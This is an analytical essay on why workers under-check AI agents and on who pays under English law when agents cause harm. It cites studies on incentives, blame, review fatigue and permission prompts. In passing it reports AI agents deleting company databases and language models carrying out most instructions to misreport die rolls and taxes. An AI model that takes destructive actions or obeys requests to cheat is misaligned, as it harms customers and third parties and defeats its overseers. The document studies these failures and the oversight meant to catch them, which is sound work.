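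A salaried employee who checks during paid hours passes much of the $60 cost to the firm. If the worker bears only $15 of it, the check is worth doing because it saves the worker $18. But if the firm pays a bonus for output, and the worker could have earned $30 in bonus pay in the time the check takes, the worker's cost rises to $45 and the worker skips the check.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why bonuses can backfire. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding those parts draws the worker's attention away from the rest. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality or neglect the machines they share. A fixed wage can therefore be better than a bonus, even when the employer has a good measure of output. The employer can also split the job, giving one person the work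 that is easy to measure and another the work that isn't. With AI agents, this could mean paying one employee per completed task and another a fixed salary to review the tasks.

Targets for using AI create a similar problem. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many employees stopped close to the target, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company lowered the target to 100 and revised the incentives, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about 90% of the drop. Sales employees' monthly sales rose by 7%.

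This is good evidence that employees will pursue a usage target instead of doing more useful work. It is weaker evidence about checking, because the employees were asking an assistant questions and the researchers didn't measure missed errors. Still, a target that counts completed agent runs would reward workers for starting another run rather than reviewing the last one.

Some employers have noticed the problem. Amazon ranked employees by their use of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats the ranking as a cautionary example. Amazon has since warned engineers against using token counts as performance targets, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades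 employees on their use of AI but gives no credit for time saved, according to Stoller's *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (2026). That removes one reason to rush, though the grade could still encourage employees to use AI where it adds little.

### Careful workers can still use agents too much

Checking each task properly doesn't guarantee that the task was worth giving to an agent. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses driving to explain this distinction between care and activity level. Under a negligence rule, drivers pay only if they fail to take reasonable care. A careful driver can therefore ignore the accidents that careful driving still causes, and may go out "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they have a reason to consider how often they drive as well as how carefully.

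A workplace rule can have the same effect as a negligence rule. Suppose a firm tells employees to check every agent run and never blames anyone who did. Even after the check, the customer records update has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a $100,000 loss, so each run carries $20 of expected harm. If a run is worth $70 and the check costs $60, a worker who ignores the remaining harm sees a $10 gain, but the run leaves everyone together $10 worse off. Over 250 nights a year, a worker who follows the rule perfectly can create $5,000 of expected harm for a benefit of $2,500, before subtracting that harm.

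The comparison with driving is limited because an employer can directly control how much its workers use agents. It can forbid nightly runs or reserve agents for tasks that are worth the risk. If an employer sets a quota for agent use, it has chosen that level of use, and a worker who meets the quota isn't exploiting anyone.

### How small differences can change behavior abruptly

The checking formula assumes that the worker uses an agent. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang and colleagues also let the worker do the task by hand. The worker in their model chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking, and redoes the task themselves if they find an error. The worker's institution gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, but bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

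In the model, workers settle into one of three patterns: doing everything by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating and checking. In one numerical example, the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4 units for the worker and 2.6 for the institution.

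Suppose two employees are both bad at spotting the AI's errors. Doing the task by hand takes one of them 1.3 units of effort and the other 1.5. The faster employee keeps working by hand, because delegating would save 1.3 units but lose 1.4. The slower one delegates everything and checks nothing, for a personal gain of 0.1. That decision loses the institution 2.15 units, about 30% of the value it had been getting from the slower employee's work.

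Behavior changes abruptly because all tasks in the model are identical. If delegating one task without checking benefits the worker, delegating all of them does too. When Huang and colleagues added a personal cost that rises steeply with the amount delegated, some workers delegated only part of their work. This made the switch more gradual, but some workers still delegated in ways that harmed the institution.

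A better AI can leave an employer worse off with some workers. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating without checking, so the faster worker starts doing so too. The employer then loses about 0.9 units compared with that worker's manual work. It gains from the slower worker, who was already delegating everything. Workers who are good at finding errors are more likely to delegate and check the results, which can benefit both them and the employer.

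Tight deadlines can also lead employees to check too little. If they have no time to do a task by hand or check the agent's work properly, some who would otherwise have done the task themselves delegate it without checking. An employer that sets such deadlines shares responsibility for the result.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the pattern visible, so the numbers don't show how common it is. They also fitted the model to data from a clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases, the AI alone in 14, and the clinician with the AI in 15. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI than without it. The two-case difference between the clinician's results with and without the AI could easily be due to chance, and they present this as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not a test of it.

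### Careers, pride and activity logs

Fear of losing a job can be enough to make a worker check. If a failure would certainly lead to dismissal, and dismissal would cost the worker $50,000, the check in the customer records example saves the worker $90 on average, which is more than the $60 of effort it takes. If only half of failures lead to dismissal, the saving falls to $45 and the worker skips the check. Career concerns can also discourage checking, because a manager may notice slow work every week, while a worker who runs one unchecked update each working day will cause a failure only about once every two years.

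Many people also care about doing good work and not hurting customers. The formula can include this by counting part of other people's losses as the worker's own. A worker with a 10% loss share would check if they cared about each dollar lost by others as much as 26 cents of their own money. Caring that much doesn't require unusual selflessness, and it may explain why many employees check their work even when nobody would blame them for not checking.

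Workers' pride in careful work may weaken when checks almost never find anything. *When better AI makes oversight harder*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summary of research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The underlying argument is about the cost of motivating people to stay vigilant. It gives a reason to expect attention to fade, but doesn't measure how much pride remains in a particular profession.

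Activity logs address the hidden-action problem more directly. Holmstrom proved that even imperfect information about a worker's effort can make both the employer and the worker better off, as long as it adds to what the employer can already infer from the result. A record showing that a careful worker spent eight minutes on the list of proposed changes could protect them after an unlucky failure. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a reward for visible checking led more workers to check and reduced the range of cases in which AI harmed the institution.

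A log may show that a window was open but not whether anyone read what was in it. Employees who sent pointless queries to meet a target could also leave a list of changes open without reading it. Yin and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a small fraction of tasks and paying workers who find them. This rewards successful checking even if the AI rarely fails on its own. If the agent acts on live records, the firm would have to plant the errors in a preview so that missed ones did no damage.

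### When skipping the check is right

A worker checks too little when they skip checks that are worth their cost, but many checks are not worth it. If the firm keeps a backup that limits the loss in the customer records example to $10,000, the $60 check reduces the expected loss by only $18. The worker should skip it, even if they would bear the entire loss. The same is true if the loss stays at $100,000 but the agent becomes one-tenth as likely to cause it, with or without a check.

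Some of an agent's outputs also deserve more attention than others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study left confident cases to the AI and sent uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the predictions added almost nothing. So a worker who checks only the uncertain cases may be using their time well, if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But if an agent can delete a database, a single confident mistake could outweigh many hours saved.

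### Moral hazard or overconfidence

A worker may also skip a check because they think the agent is safer than it is. Suppose a business owner would bear the whole $100,000 loss, but believes the agent fails only 1 time in 5,000 without a check and 1 in 50,000 with one. The owner expects the check to save $18 and skips it. The check is also worth $18 to an employee who knows the true risk but bears only 10% of the loss, so the employee skips it too. An observer couldn't tell from their behavior that only the employee's choice is moral hazard.

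Overconfident people can also make themselves worse off. In the model by Huang and colleagues, if the employee whose manual work costs 1.3 units believes that the AI succeeds 70% of the time when the true figure is 65%, they delegate without checking. They expect to gain 0.6 units but lose 0.1 on average. Jer Crane, who lost the PocketOS database, may have been overconfident, since he was risking his own company.

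Experience may not correct the mistake quickly. A worker who runs 250 unchecked updates a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance of failure, has about a 61% chance of getting through the year without a failure. The worker may then reasonably conclude that the agent is reliable, even though a year is too short to tell.

A worker may check an agent's work too little because they overestimate the agent or because their interests differ from the firm's, and these causes call for different remedies. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who divide limited effort among projects. When workers overestimate the AI, they withdraw effort too quickly, and a more capable system can then produce worse results overall. Correcting their beliefs helps. But even workers with accurate beliefs may choose differently from what the firm wants, because the firm pays to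 run the AI. Charging workers part of that cost can bring their choices closer to what the firm wants. Their model concerns the cost of running AI, not accidents, but the same distinction between mistaken beliefs and differing interests applies to checking.

An employee can have both problems. Someone who bears 10% of the loss and underestimates the risk tenfold expects the $60 check to save them only $1.80. Telling them the true risk or making them bear the whole loss would each raise that to $18, which is still less than the check costs, so neither change alone is enough to make them check.

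## What studies show about care, blame and extra work for coworkers

A worker may approve an agent's action without reading it because they expect someone else to bear the loss, because they trust the agent too much, or because they have stopped paying attention after many approval requests that day. Experiments show that how people delegate affects how honestly they behave, and that reviewers miss most dangerous commands when nothing is at stake. These experiments are much weaker evidence that workers take less care because others bear the loss.

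### Vague instructions make cheating easier

Some of the best evidence on delegating to machines concerns dishonesty rather than carelessness. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people in the US watched ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest participants earned 35 cents, but they could have earned 60 by reporting ten sixes.

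In one study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. In another, with 801 participants, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The two studies gave almost the same results.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
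| A program that followed rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vaguer methods of instructing an AI let people profit from cheating without explicitly asking for it. Many instructions to office agents are closer to these vaguer methods than to explicit rules. For example, a manager who tells an agent to clear a backlog of refund claims by Friday never has to say "reject the difficult ones unread".

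The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a random choice had about a 14% chance of being honest. The main findings held when the researchers compared the totals people reported, but random settings would inflate those too. Vagueness can't explain the drop from 95% to 75%, because participants who wrote rules had to state every false number. Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected that drop.

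In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask the AI model to cheat more than the human. A follow-up used a tax game in which hiding income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. On average, participants asked human agents to declare 85.0% of income and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference.

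Human and AI agents differed more in how often they complied. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. AI models carried out roughly 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness was much less effective for most models. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents would respond.

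A firm that replaces a human assistant with an agent may lose a safeguard it never had to design. A person who receives a dubious instruction may refuse out of conscience or fear of getting into trouble. An agent has no job to lose, so any refusal has to come from its training or from limits somebody has set.

These experiments don't test moral hazard as economists usually define it, because Köbis and colleagues changed how people gave instructions, not how much of the loss they would bear. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and nobody punished them for it.

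### Delegating a harmful decision can reduce the punishment

How much a worker expects to lose depends partly on whether others will blame them. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied blame in groups of four students in Zurich. One player, the decider, could split 20 points equally, with 5 for everyone, or unequally, with 9 each for the decider and a partner and 1 each for the other two. The decider could also leave the choice to the partner, who would gain just as much from the unequal split. In some groups, one of the other two could then spend 1 point to take up to 7 points away from the rest.

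Deciders who chose the unequal split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and their partner chose it, the decider lost 1.31 points and the partner lost 3.96. Bartling and Fischbacher also let some deciders delegate to a die with a 40% chance of producing the unequal split. When it did, the decider lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing that split directly. Delegating to a die, which has no intentions, therefore also reduced the decider's punishment, though by less than delegating to a person.

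Deciders took advantage of this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. But the threat of a personal loss through punishment also made harm less common, even though deciders could easily pass on some of the blame. The unequal split occurred in 80% of the groups without punishment and 39% of the groups with it. Each of these percentages comes from only about 35 deciders.

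Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether delegating to an algorithm similarly reduces blame. Their 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was another participant for some and an algorithm with the same error rate for others. The person affected could then raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4.

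After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30 on average, and people who had relied on their own answers received €0.85. With a human delegate, the figures were €0.83 and €0.73, a gap that could easily be due to chance. All four averages are rewards, so "less punishment" here means a larger reward.

This is weak evidence that machines are better scapegoats than people. The gap for the algorithm was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), and it was one of four such comparisons. Feier and colleagues also didn't test whether it was larger than the gap for human delegates. Participants didn't delegate significantly more often to the algorithm (56%) than to the human (46%). They may not have foreseen any leniency, or may have cared more about getting the answers right.

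*Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) describes an experiment in which people held selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but punished both equally. Opinions about responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to what a worker will lose.

### The nearest person may take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which automation leaves a person with more blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

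One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct reading of the reactor's water level, and the indirect reading they relied on was wrong. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

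Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage gave too little attention to the people who had designed the control room and put off the repairs. Amazon's "user error" explanation for its Kiro outage may be similar, if the engineer didn't know how much the agent could delete. Elish picked a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens.

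Newer experiments give the idea some support. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a mistake made by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants, with nothing to indicate which member had caused it. They assigned an employee 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person.

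This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first study, they gave themselves about 48 points with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to a belief that an AI has less freedom to choose its actions. They didn't preregister the studies by publishing their plans in advance, and the participants had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility for an imaginary mistake. People may accept less responsibility when their own job is at risk.

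Some people blame the AI itself. In stories where a human gave or received only a general goal, participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) put more blame on whichever party carried out the harmful act, human or AI. But an AI can't pay damages or lose a job, so holding someone accountable means moving that blame to a person or a company.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a loss of business data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

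Three jurors happened to start with the same figures in one case but made different changes.

| | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One shifted fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

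If the company should absorb the AI's whole share, some blame went to the wrong party in 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. If the share should be spread in proportion, as American law more often does when one wrongdoer can't pay, the figure falls to 27%. By that standard, the user took on extra blame in 16 of 95 cases (about 17%). Some users therefore face a real risk of being blamed for what their agent did, but most of these jurors didn't put extra blame on the user.

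The evidence on how much blame a worker would receive is mixed. Participants in the German experiment handed over a whole task, and other people's responses raised or lowered their pay. The bank employees shared a task with an AI, and participants only rated the employees' responsibility. An office worker can be in either position. None of these studies observed managers deciding whether to dismiss someone or cut a bonus, and much of a worker's loss would come from those decisions.

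### How closely people review an agent's actions

Records from coding agents show what people do in real work, but not why. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a particular action but rejected 39% of its plans.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user who rejects only those requests will approve 99.9% of them all. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is unsafe. Their settings are better evidence of how careful they are. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

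Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment, so approving the command couldn't damage anything they cared about. People working on their own company's database might do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify making its automated reviewer the default. But even a considerably lower failure rate would be worrying.

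Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bearing little of the loss can't easily explain this decline, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start. They may have become tired or bored, or come to trust the agent after 50 harmless requests. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands.

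Someone who approves everything an agent does may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.

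Many experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. This can be a good use of their time if most steps are harmless. But not every interruption is about safety, since 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to react, and the agent that deleted the PocketOS database did so in nine seconds.

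Anthropic also used its model to classify nearly a million actions by its business customers' agents, and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take about four that nobody can undo. Some of these would be as minor as sending a customer an email. The difficulty for the worker is noticing the rare serious one among hundreds of routine requests.

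### Experienced developers get more work to review

Even when no accident happens, a worker who checks too little can leave the checking to a coworker. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied this in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot became available as a preview in June 2021 and officially supported only some programming languages. The researchers compared changes in activity between projects that used those languages and other projects.

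Among less active contributors, those who had previously contributed least gained the most. They made 43.5% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and proposed 17.7% more changes for review. The most active contributors, who do much of the reviewing, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Proposed changes also needed 2.4% more revision before the projects could accept them.

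The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole 19% drop. If an experienced developer spent half their time on reviews, 6.5% more reviews of the same length would leave about 6.5% less time for their own code. To account for the rest of the drop, each review must also have taken longer, or something else must have changed. The researchers suggest that AI-assisted code was harder to review because contributors didn't fully understand it, but the experienced developers may also have changed their priorities for other reasons.

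In 2021, Copilot suggested code as a person typed, so these figures may not apply to agents that write whole programs. Agents could increase the review work by producing far more code, or reduce it by testing and correcting the code first. Open-source contributors are also often volunteers who do extra reviews in their own unpaid time, while firms pay for much of the time salaried reviewers spend.

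The open-source project cURL is a more extreme case. It used to pay people for reporting security flaws, but Xu and colleagues note that it ended the payments in January 2026, after many AI-generated reports took up reviewers' time without revealing useful problems. Someone who sent in a worthless report lost almost nothing and might have won a reward, while reviewers lost time and honest researchers could no longer earn money for finding real flaws.

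This kind of loss is easy to miss because it is spread over many small tasks. It also weakens review by colleagues, the safeguard Amazon required for changes to live systems in response to its Kiro outage. A colleague with too much to review may approve changes as automatically as Anthropic's testers did.

### What a direct test of moral hazard would need

None of these studies tests directly for moral hazard, which would require varying how much workers stand to lose while keeping the agent and the tasks the same. Bartling and Fischbacher came closest, because they compared people who could lose money with people who couldn't. But those people delegated to other people or a die, and they were choosing whether to be unfair rather than how carefully to check.

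Data from ordinary workplaces can't easily show whether having more to lose makes workers more careful with their agents. A senior engineer may have more to lose than a junior one, but also has more skill, broader access and harder tasks, and any of these could affect how many accidents the engineer's agent causes. INFORMS's *When Does Artificial Intelligence Trigger Employees to “Game the System”?* (2025), an opinion piece by Samuele Murtinu, argues that employees can use AI to reduce their effort while still looking productive, because managers don't know how much faster the work should go. This is plausible, but Murtinu offers no measurements.

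In a better experiment, researchers could give every worker the same agent, the same tasks and a $100 bonus. One randomly chosen group would lose $5 of the bonus for missing a planted error, and the other would lose $50. If the $50 group checked more, the stakes would explain the difference. Researchers could measure misplaced trust by asking workers beforehand how often they expected the agent to fail. They could measure fatigue by planting the error at a random point in the session.

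This wouldn't require an unusually large study. Suppose the group with less to lose caught 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did, and the other group caught 20%. With about 530 people in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's experiment had almost that many participants in total.

The researchers could also add a group that earns a reward for checking. In the model by Huang and colleagues, this kind of reward made more workers check. If neither the reward nor the larger penalty helped real workers catch more errors, charging them for accidents would mostly punish them for mistakes they could not spot. An employer would then do better to send them fewer requests or limit what the agent can delete.

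## When the firm must pay outsiders

When a worker's AI agent harms someone outside the firm, the victim will usually want the firm to pay, because few employees could afford to. In England, the victim's lawyer would look first for a contract with the firm, then for a careless employee, then for carelessness by the firm itself, and finally for one of the few duties that a firm can't pass to anyone else. If the lawyer finds none of these, the victim usually bears the loss.

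Very few cases about AI have reached the English courts, so the best guide is a forecast of how they would rule. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published one in July 2026 as its final legal statement on liability for AI harms. The statement doesn't bind judges, but *AI and liability* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, predicts that they will find it persuasive. The statement covers only harm that nobody intended. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it also leaves out data protection law, which gives people a separate right to compensation when a firm mishandles their personal data.

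A hypothetical accident helps to compare the possible claims. A coordinator at a van hire firm asks an agent to clear a backlog of maintenance tickets. The agent closes a ticket about worn brakes, although no mechanic has repaired them. The van goes out, its brakes fail, and it hits a bakery, causing £40,000 of damage. The bakery has never dealt with the hire firm.

### What a contract changes

A customer with a contract often has the simplest claim, because it may only have to show that the firm broke a promise. If a software company promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time, a 30-hour outage breaks that promise, whether an agent, an employee or a power cut caused it. The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies that supply and use AI, and sees no special difficulty in a contract about AI.

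The same contract can also limit the customer's compensation. It might cap the amount at one month's fees, even if the customer is a car rental company that lost a weekend's business. English law restricts such terms, and a firm can't use one to avoid liability for a death or injury that its negligence caused. But a business customer that accepted a low cap may recover much less than it lost.

The bakery has no contract, so no cap applies to it, but it also has no promise to rely on and must show that somebody did something wrong.

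### A careless employee, but not a careless agent

Negligence is the usual claim between strangers. The bakery must show that someone owed it a duty to take care, that this person fell short of a reasonable standard, and that the failure caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If that person was an employee doing their job, the firm is vicariously liable, which means it must pay even if it did nothing wrong.

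The UKJT applies this rule to employees who use AI. If the coordinator approved sixty ticket closures without reading them, and one was plainly labeled "brakes", the bakery has a good claim against the firm. The bakery doesn't have to prove that the firm trained the coordinator badly or chose a poor agent.

Holding the firm liable is difficult when the only mistake was the AI agent's. An employer can be vicariously liable only for a wrong committed by another legal person. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a legal wrong, and the UKJT concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does.

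This can leave the bakery worse off than if the firm had used a human clerk. If a clerk had carelessly closed the brake ticket by hand, the firm would have had to pay, however well it had selected and supervised the clerk. When an agent makes the same mistake, the bakery has to find a person whose carelessness caused it. A firm that replaces clerks with agents may therefore stop paying for some accidents it used to pay for, even if accidents are just as frequent.

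How often the firm must pay will depend on what judges expect of the people who supervise agents. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A worker who misses something that most attentive people would miss may not have been negligent. But a firm that relied on that worker as its only safeguard might have been negligent if it should have known how poorly people perform such checks.

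### The firm's own carelessness

The bakery can claim against the firm for the firm's own negligence without identifying a careless employee. According to Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the UKJT expects courts to examine, among other things, which AI the firm deployed, how it was tested, whether the firm took reasonable steps to choose a model, and whether using AI for the task was reasonable at all. Expert witnesses and industry guidance will help set the standard.

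The hire firm would probably be asked why an agent could close a brake ticket without a mechanic's approval. The industry surveys of access suggest that broad permissions are common, but a common practice can still be negligent. The Australian Signals Directorate's warning about agents with excessive privileges would also make it harder for a firm to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

The firm might reply that the agent's own decision caused the crash, not anything the firm did. The UKJT largely rejects this argument, comparing an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually don't relieve a careless adult of responsibility. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

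That conclusion concerns causation, meaning whether the agent's decision breaks the link between a person's carelessness and the harm. The bakery still has to prove the carelessness, so the firm is not automatically liable for its agent's mistakes, even though everyone knows that agents make them. Freshfields also reports the UKJT's view that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", apart from a narrow strict liability for defective products that applies mainly to AI built into physical goods.

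A claim can succeed even if records are missing. When a defendant's own breach of duty has made something hard to prove, English courts can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. They did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to measure the noise that a seaman worked in. Mandagere reports that the UKJT expects a similar approach if, for example, a developer should have recorded certain inputs but didn't. A firm therefore can't count on being safer if it keeps no logs.

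Several firms' mistakes may also combine to cause harm. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the UKJT's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently release the same amount of waste into a river, and only the total is enough to cause harm. Neither can avoid liability by showing that its own waste would have been harmless alone, because a court can hold a party liable for materially contributing to the damage.

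Whether the firm must pay also depends on the kind of loss. English courts usually refuse to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered the value of the damaged metal and the profit on that batch, but not the profit on four more batches it couldn't make without power. Similarly, the bakery can claim for its ruined ovens, but a café that loses customers because the police close the street probably gets nothing.

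This rule leaves many victims of office agents without a negligence claim. Agents mostly cause missed orders, wrong invoices and hours of extra work, which rarely involve property damage or injury. The drivers stranded at the counters of rental companies that used PocketOS would have faced this problem if they had sued PocketOS in England. They could have turned to the rental companies, which had taken their bookings but hadn't deleted anything.

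Refusing to use AI doesn't fully protect a firm either. Mandagere cites the UKJT's example of a solicitor who fails to advise a client to consider an AI tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. That failure could be negligent if a competent solicitor would have given the advice.

### When the agent speaks for the firm

It is harder for firms to blame software when the harm comes from a message sent in their name. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the airline's website, customers couldn't get the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

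The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and couldn't expect him to check one part of its website against another. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

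*Moffatt* doesn't establish that a firm must pay for every mistake its AI makes. The tribunal found that the airline itself had been careless, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave information, with no employee involved. *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (New Law Journal, 2026) summarizes an article by Mary Young on how the traditional rules on misrepresentation are hard to apply to large language models.

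The UKJT would probably reach a similar result on similar facts. Slaughter and May, another law firm, explains that a business can be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf or implies that the answers are accurate. The carelessness may be in how people designed, tested or deployed the chatbot. Someone who passes on text as AI-generated, without claiming to know whether it is true, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

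In an older English case, British Gas sent a former customer, Lisa Ferguson, months of bills and threats for money she didn't owe. When she sued for harassment, the company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. In 2009 the Court of Appeal rejected that argument and let her claim proceed, pointing out that people program computers and enter the data. The same reasoning could help a stranger who receives demands for someone else's debt because an agent merged two customer records, if the letters continue for long enough.

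A firm would gain little under defamation law by not reviewing its AI's statements. Mishcon de Reya does report that the UKJT would be more likely to treat a firm as the publisher of an AI's statement if someone at the firm reviewed it first. But a firm that deliberately uses AI to publish statements as part of its business is also likely to count as the publisher, and Whittaker notes that several common defences aren't available for wholly AI-generated statements that no person reviewed.

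### Duties that a firm can't pass on

A few duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with the firm no matter who carries out the work. The UKJT's main example is a National Health Service trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust has taken on. Mishcon de Reya adds that the trust is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

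This is the main exception to the rule that victims bear the harm when the firm isn't at fault, but it may not apply when nobody is at fault. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin cite the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a child suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that a school could be liable for the contractor's negligence, but it did not make schools liable for accidents that no one could reasonably have prevented. If nobody was careless, including the trust and the developer, the patient's lawyers would have to persuade a court to go further than *Woodland* did.

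Such duties are also rare and arise mostly where someone vulnerable is in the defendant's care, for example in a hospital, school or prison. Employers owe their staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work, so a coworker physically injured by an agent's mistake may have a stronger claim than a passer-by. The hire firm had taken on no responsibility for the bakery, so the exception doesn't apply.

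### The same crash with and without carelessness

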